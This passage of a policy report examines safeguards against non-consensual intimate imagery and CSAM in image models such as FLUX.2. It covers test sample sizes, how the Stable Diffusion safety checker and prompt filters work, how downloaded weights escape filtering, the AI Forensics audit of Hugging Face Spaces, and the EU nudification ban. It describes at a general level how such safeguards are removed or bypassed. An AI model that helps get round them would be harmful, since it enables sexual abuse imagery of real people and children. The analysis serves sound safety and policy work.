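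Each point on the curve needs enough images to distinguish the models' rates. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 24 and 36 percent, at the 5 percent significance level, requires about 225 images from each model. Detecting a difference between 2 and 4 percent requires more than 1,100 from each. The gun experiment used about 50 images per model, which was enough to show that ESD had failed but not which of the two best methods was better.

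Most of this testing is possible without illegal material. Testers could use adult nudity depicting no real person for the main curve. For photo editing, they could suppress a harmless edit, such as putting the person in an uploaded picture into a particular uniform, and measure how much training it takes to restore it. That proxy would have the same weakness as the glasses proxy used by Creţu and colleagues, but it would at least test whether a safeguard on edits of real people's pictures survives re-tuning. Tests on CSAM itself would need legal authorisation of the kind Britain is introducing.

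Outsiders can run part of the test on the released FLUX.2 weights, using another company's model for comparison. Black Forest Labs could arrange the full test with a contractor, as it did with Cinder, and publish the curves without the training details that would help an attacker repeat it.

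## What do filters and hosting platforms add?

Filters can catch many of the harmful images that a safety-trained model still produces, as long as someone other than the user runs the filters. Websites and apps that generate images for the public can do this, but many don't. An audit of popular tools on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, found that only 3 percent checked their output for prohibited images.

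### How a filter works

A service can check a request at three points. Before generation, a prompt filter searches the text for banned words or uses a classifier to estimate what the user wants. If the user uploads a picture, another classifier can check it for nudity or for a child. After generation, an image classifier checks the result, and the service returns the picture or shows an error.

Checking the prompt saves compute because it stops a bad request before image generation starts. But harmless wording can still lead to a nude picture, so a service that checks only prompts will miss some. An output classifier examines the picture itself, but to recognise NCII it also needs the upload, as a human labeller does.

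Stable Diffusion's safety checker is an early example of an output filter. It turns the finished picture into a vector with CLIP's image encoder, then compares that vector with stored vectors for a list of sexual concepts. In simplified form, it flags a picture $x$ if, for any concept $i$ on the list,

$$\cos\bigl(f_I(x),c_i\bigr)>\tau_i$$

where $f_I$ is the encoder, $c_i$ the stored vector and $\tau_i$ a threshold for that concept. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, describe how a typical web tool uses it. The model generates the picture, the checker examines it before the user sees it, and a flagged picture triggers a message asking the user to try another idea. The checker covers only sexual content, and it has no way of knowing whether the person shown is real or has consented.

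Lowering a filter's thresholds catches more nudity but also blocks more harmless pictures. Suppose a service generates a million images, 1 percent of them violative, and its classifier has the average error rates that Alam and colleagues measured for their judge, missing 11 percent of unsafe images and wrongly flagging 10 percent of safe ones. It would block 8,900 violative images, let 1,100 through, and block 99,000 harmless ones. Few businesses would accept that many false alarms, so the service would probably raise the thresholds and let more violative images through. A safety-trained model eases this problem because it generates fewer violative images for the filter to catch.

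### Why the same filter does less for a download

On a hosted service, requests reach the model through the operator's software, so users can't leave out the filter as someone who downloads the weights can. The operator can also improve the filter at any time, and everyone gets the new version at once.

Hosting also helps the operator detect people who keep trying. Suppose the invented model from earlier, with a violative rate of 0.4 percent, is hosted with a filter that catches 90 percent of violative images. Only 0.04 percent of generated images would then be violative and reach the user, so an attacker would need about 7,500 tries, instead of 748 without the filter, for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. Over those 7,500 tries, the filter would block about 27 violative images, giving the operator plenty of reason to close the account. An attacker who runs the model at home can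 do so without the filter, and no operator sees the attempts.

A filter on a downloaded model still has some use for people with a reason to leave it on, such as a school or small business that wants to avoid accidental nudity.

### What did Black Forest Labs test?

Black Forest Labs says in the opening summary of its February 2026 post that industry-standard moderation can eliminate "most, if not all" of the remaining NCII and CSAM vulnerabilities in FLUX.2. It is more cautious in the results section, where it writes that later evaluations with Cinder, its outside tester, "suggested" that moderation can nearly eliminate them.

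The post doesn't define the industry-standard moderation used in those evaluations, which may have been the filters that come with the weights, a commercial product, or several layers together. It also doesn't report how many vulnerabilities there were before and after moderation, or how many harmless requests the moderation blocked. The number of harmless requests blocked matters because a filter that rejected every picture of a person would also eliminate the vulnerabilities.

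The result also depends on which prompts Cinder used. If Cinder replayed attacks that had already worked on the unfiltered model, it measured how many known attacks the filters stop. An attacker facing a filtered service would look for requests that get past both the filter and the model, and those may be different requests. Even if Cinder had run 3,800 hostile prompts through a filtered model, with one image each and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.08 percent, or nearly 800 images in a million similar attempts.

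The claim is still plausible for services that run good filters on an unmodified model. The clearest case is Black Forest Labs' own hosted service, where the company filters sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and depictions of self-harm. The company also has a reporting relationship with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

A business that has fine-tuned the model is less protected. If ordinary fine-tuning raises the violative rate from 0.4 to 4 percent, the same filter lets through ten times as many violative images. The filter may also work less well on the new style of picture. He and colleagues suspected this when Stable Diffusion's checker blocked fewer images from their cartoon-trained models. The claim does not apply to someone running the weights at home without filters.

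### Can a licence make people use filters?

Black Forest Labs uses licence terms to try to extend filtering to other people's services. The non-commercial licence for its larger FLUX.2 models allows free personal and research use but requires filters or manual review. The two smallest models do not have this requirement.

A licence sets conditions on using the weights. If a website breaks these conditions, the developer can withdraw permission, ask the host to take the site down, or sue, but it has to find the breach first. Black Forest Labs doesn't say how many takedown requests it has sent or how many succeeded.

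Public tools are the easiest to check because their makers often publish the code. A model developer could search for tools that use its weights and see whether the code includes a filter. AI Forensics did much the same for a whole platform, without any special access. Private servers are much harder to inspect, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone who intends to commit a crime.

### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

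Hugging Face stores models for download and also hosts Spaces, free web pages where anyone can use a model without installing it. By July 2026 it had about 1.5 million Spaces. Filters could work well in Spaces because the model runs on a server.

On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generation task, up to 100 from each. It then used a language model to look for moderation in the source code of the nearly 500 that output images or video. Only 3 percent checked the output, usually with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked the prompts or uploaded images. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that the language model may have misclassified some Spaces. The method could also miss filtering by an outside service that a Space calls, since that filtering might not appear in the Space's own code.

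The researchers then tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman and the same undisguised request to undress her. Seven complied. The researchers had taken the nine from the top of Hugging Face's default ranking by "relevance", which doesn't measure use, although press accounts, including Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, called them the nine most used tools.

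The report doesn't name the nine models, so it's unclear whether any version of FLUX was among them, whether the two that refused had safety training, or whether fine-tuning had removed the safeguards from any of the other seven. The test does show that a user of a prominent free tool often needed no skill to get a fake nude. According to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026), mainstream products such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

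In a third experiment, AI Forensics measured demand by setting up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what people asked for and returned only an error message. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages in a week. The researchers sorted the requests with a vision-language model and checked a subset by hand.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
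| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the upload | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95 percent of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 percent a lower bound for such tools, because they had not advertised their Spaces for adult content. But it could be too high. Someone whose request fails may rephrase it several times, and each new wording would count as a separate submission. The Spaces may also attract a disproportionate share of people whom mainstream products refuse, because they have fewer alternatives than people who only want to remove a background.

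Few of these requests involved public figures, so blocking celebrities' names or erasing their faces from a model would have left more than 96 percent of the requests unaffected.

### How Hugging Face and the authorities responded

AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication. Part of the company's public response is described in a letter of 30 July from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan to its chief executive, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Citing reporting by WIRED, Hassan wrote that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it. The company had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked for details of the limitations and of any Spaces removed, with answers due by 20 August.

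Hugging Face may have no single point where it can inspect every picture, because Spaces run many kinds of code written by many people. But it could test the tools without inspecting users' traffic. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that on 5 August the nonprofit ran a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and identified those able to produce NCII. The project page gives no error rates, so it's unclear how many harmless tools such a system would flag. Even so, a platform could use it to decide which Spaces a person should review first.

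France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, Pharos (the police service for reporting illegal online content) and Arcom (the media regulator). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 30 July that the Commission said it was examining the findings. The Commission pointed to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

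### Does removing modified models reduce access?

Platforms also host the fine-tuned models and LoRAs that users download. Black Forest Labs relies on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to moderate add-ons intended to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined thousands of modified models on the two platforms, including variants of Stable Diffusion and of earlier FLUX models, and found a large rise in those made to depict identifiable people. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, also titled *Deepfakes on Demand*, reports that 96 percent of the models depicting identifiable people targeted women. Many appeared intended for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which the platforms' terms prohibit. The researchers identified the models from names, descriptions and tags, so they would have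 missed any with innocuous labels.

A model of a person's face is hard to moderate because it may contain nothing sexual. The harm comes when a user combines it with a model that can draw nudity. A platform can avoid judging users' intentions by banning all models of real people, and Civitai did so in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

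Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors. When a journalist asked about the re-uploaded models, the company invited people to report violations, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It did not answer when asked whether it looked for such models itself.

The episode shows that a ban on one platform can move files to another. The ban may still have reduced downloads overall, since some users may never have found the new copies, but nobody appears to have compared downloads before and after. A fair test would count downloads of the same models on both sites for several months before and after the ban. Without such a test, the best-supported conclusion is that removal makes a model harder to find and works better when the large platforms act together.

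### What the EU ban requires

The EU has made some of these safeguards a legal matter. Its ban on "nudification" has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new provisions cover AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate or manipulate CSAM (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

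| Who | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider, who puts a system on the market or into service | The system is intended for such material, or such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards |
| Deployer, who uses a system | The deployer uses it for the purpose of making such material |
| Host, who stores or runs other people's systems | No separate rule in the new provisions |

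The ban therefore covers general photo editors whose safeguards are too weak, as well as apps sold for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards that providers can use. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them.

For open-weight developers, much depends on whether the foreseeable result is possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Re-training a model on unsafe images might count as significant. Switching off an optional filter probably would not, and loading a small add-on that someone else has trained falls in between. If regulators read the condition this way, a developer could not rely on a removable filter alone, and safety training in the weights would matter more legally.

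"Reproducible" is also open to interpretation, because a model with a very low average rate may still have a known prompt that works half the time.

The AI Act generally treats a model as one component of a system, so it is also uncertain when publishing weights counts as putting a system on the market. If it does count, an open licence doesn't protect the publisher, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. The author of a Space who offers a model to the public as a finished tool looks more clearly like a provider.

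Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €2.8 million. Someone who makes fake nudes for private purposes is largely outside the ban, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law may still apply. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making sexually explicit fakes of a person and then sharing them publicly.

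The Next Web argued in July that the ban would miss its target because it aims at apps while the models stay available on Hugging Face. This argument understates the duty on general-purpose tools, but it is right that the ban leaves hosted models available. Defenders of open repositories reply that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that the same reasoning would make any cloud provider responsible for its customers. Their defense is stronger for stored files than for Spaces, where the platform's own computers may produce the picture. Under the Digital Services Act, a host must give people a way to report illegal content, and it risks losing its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves such content up.

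The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).
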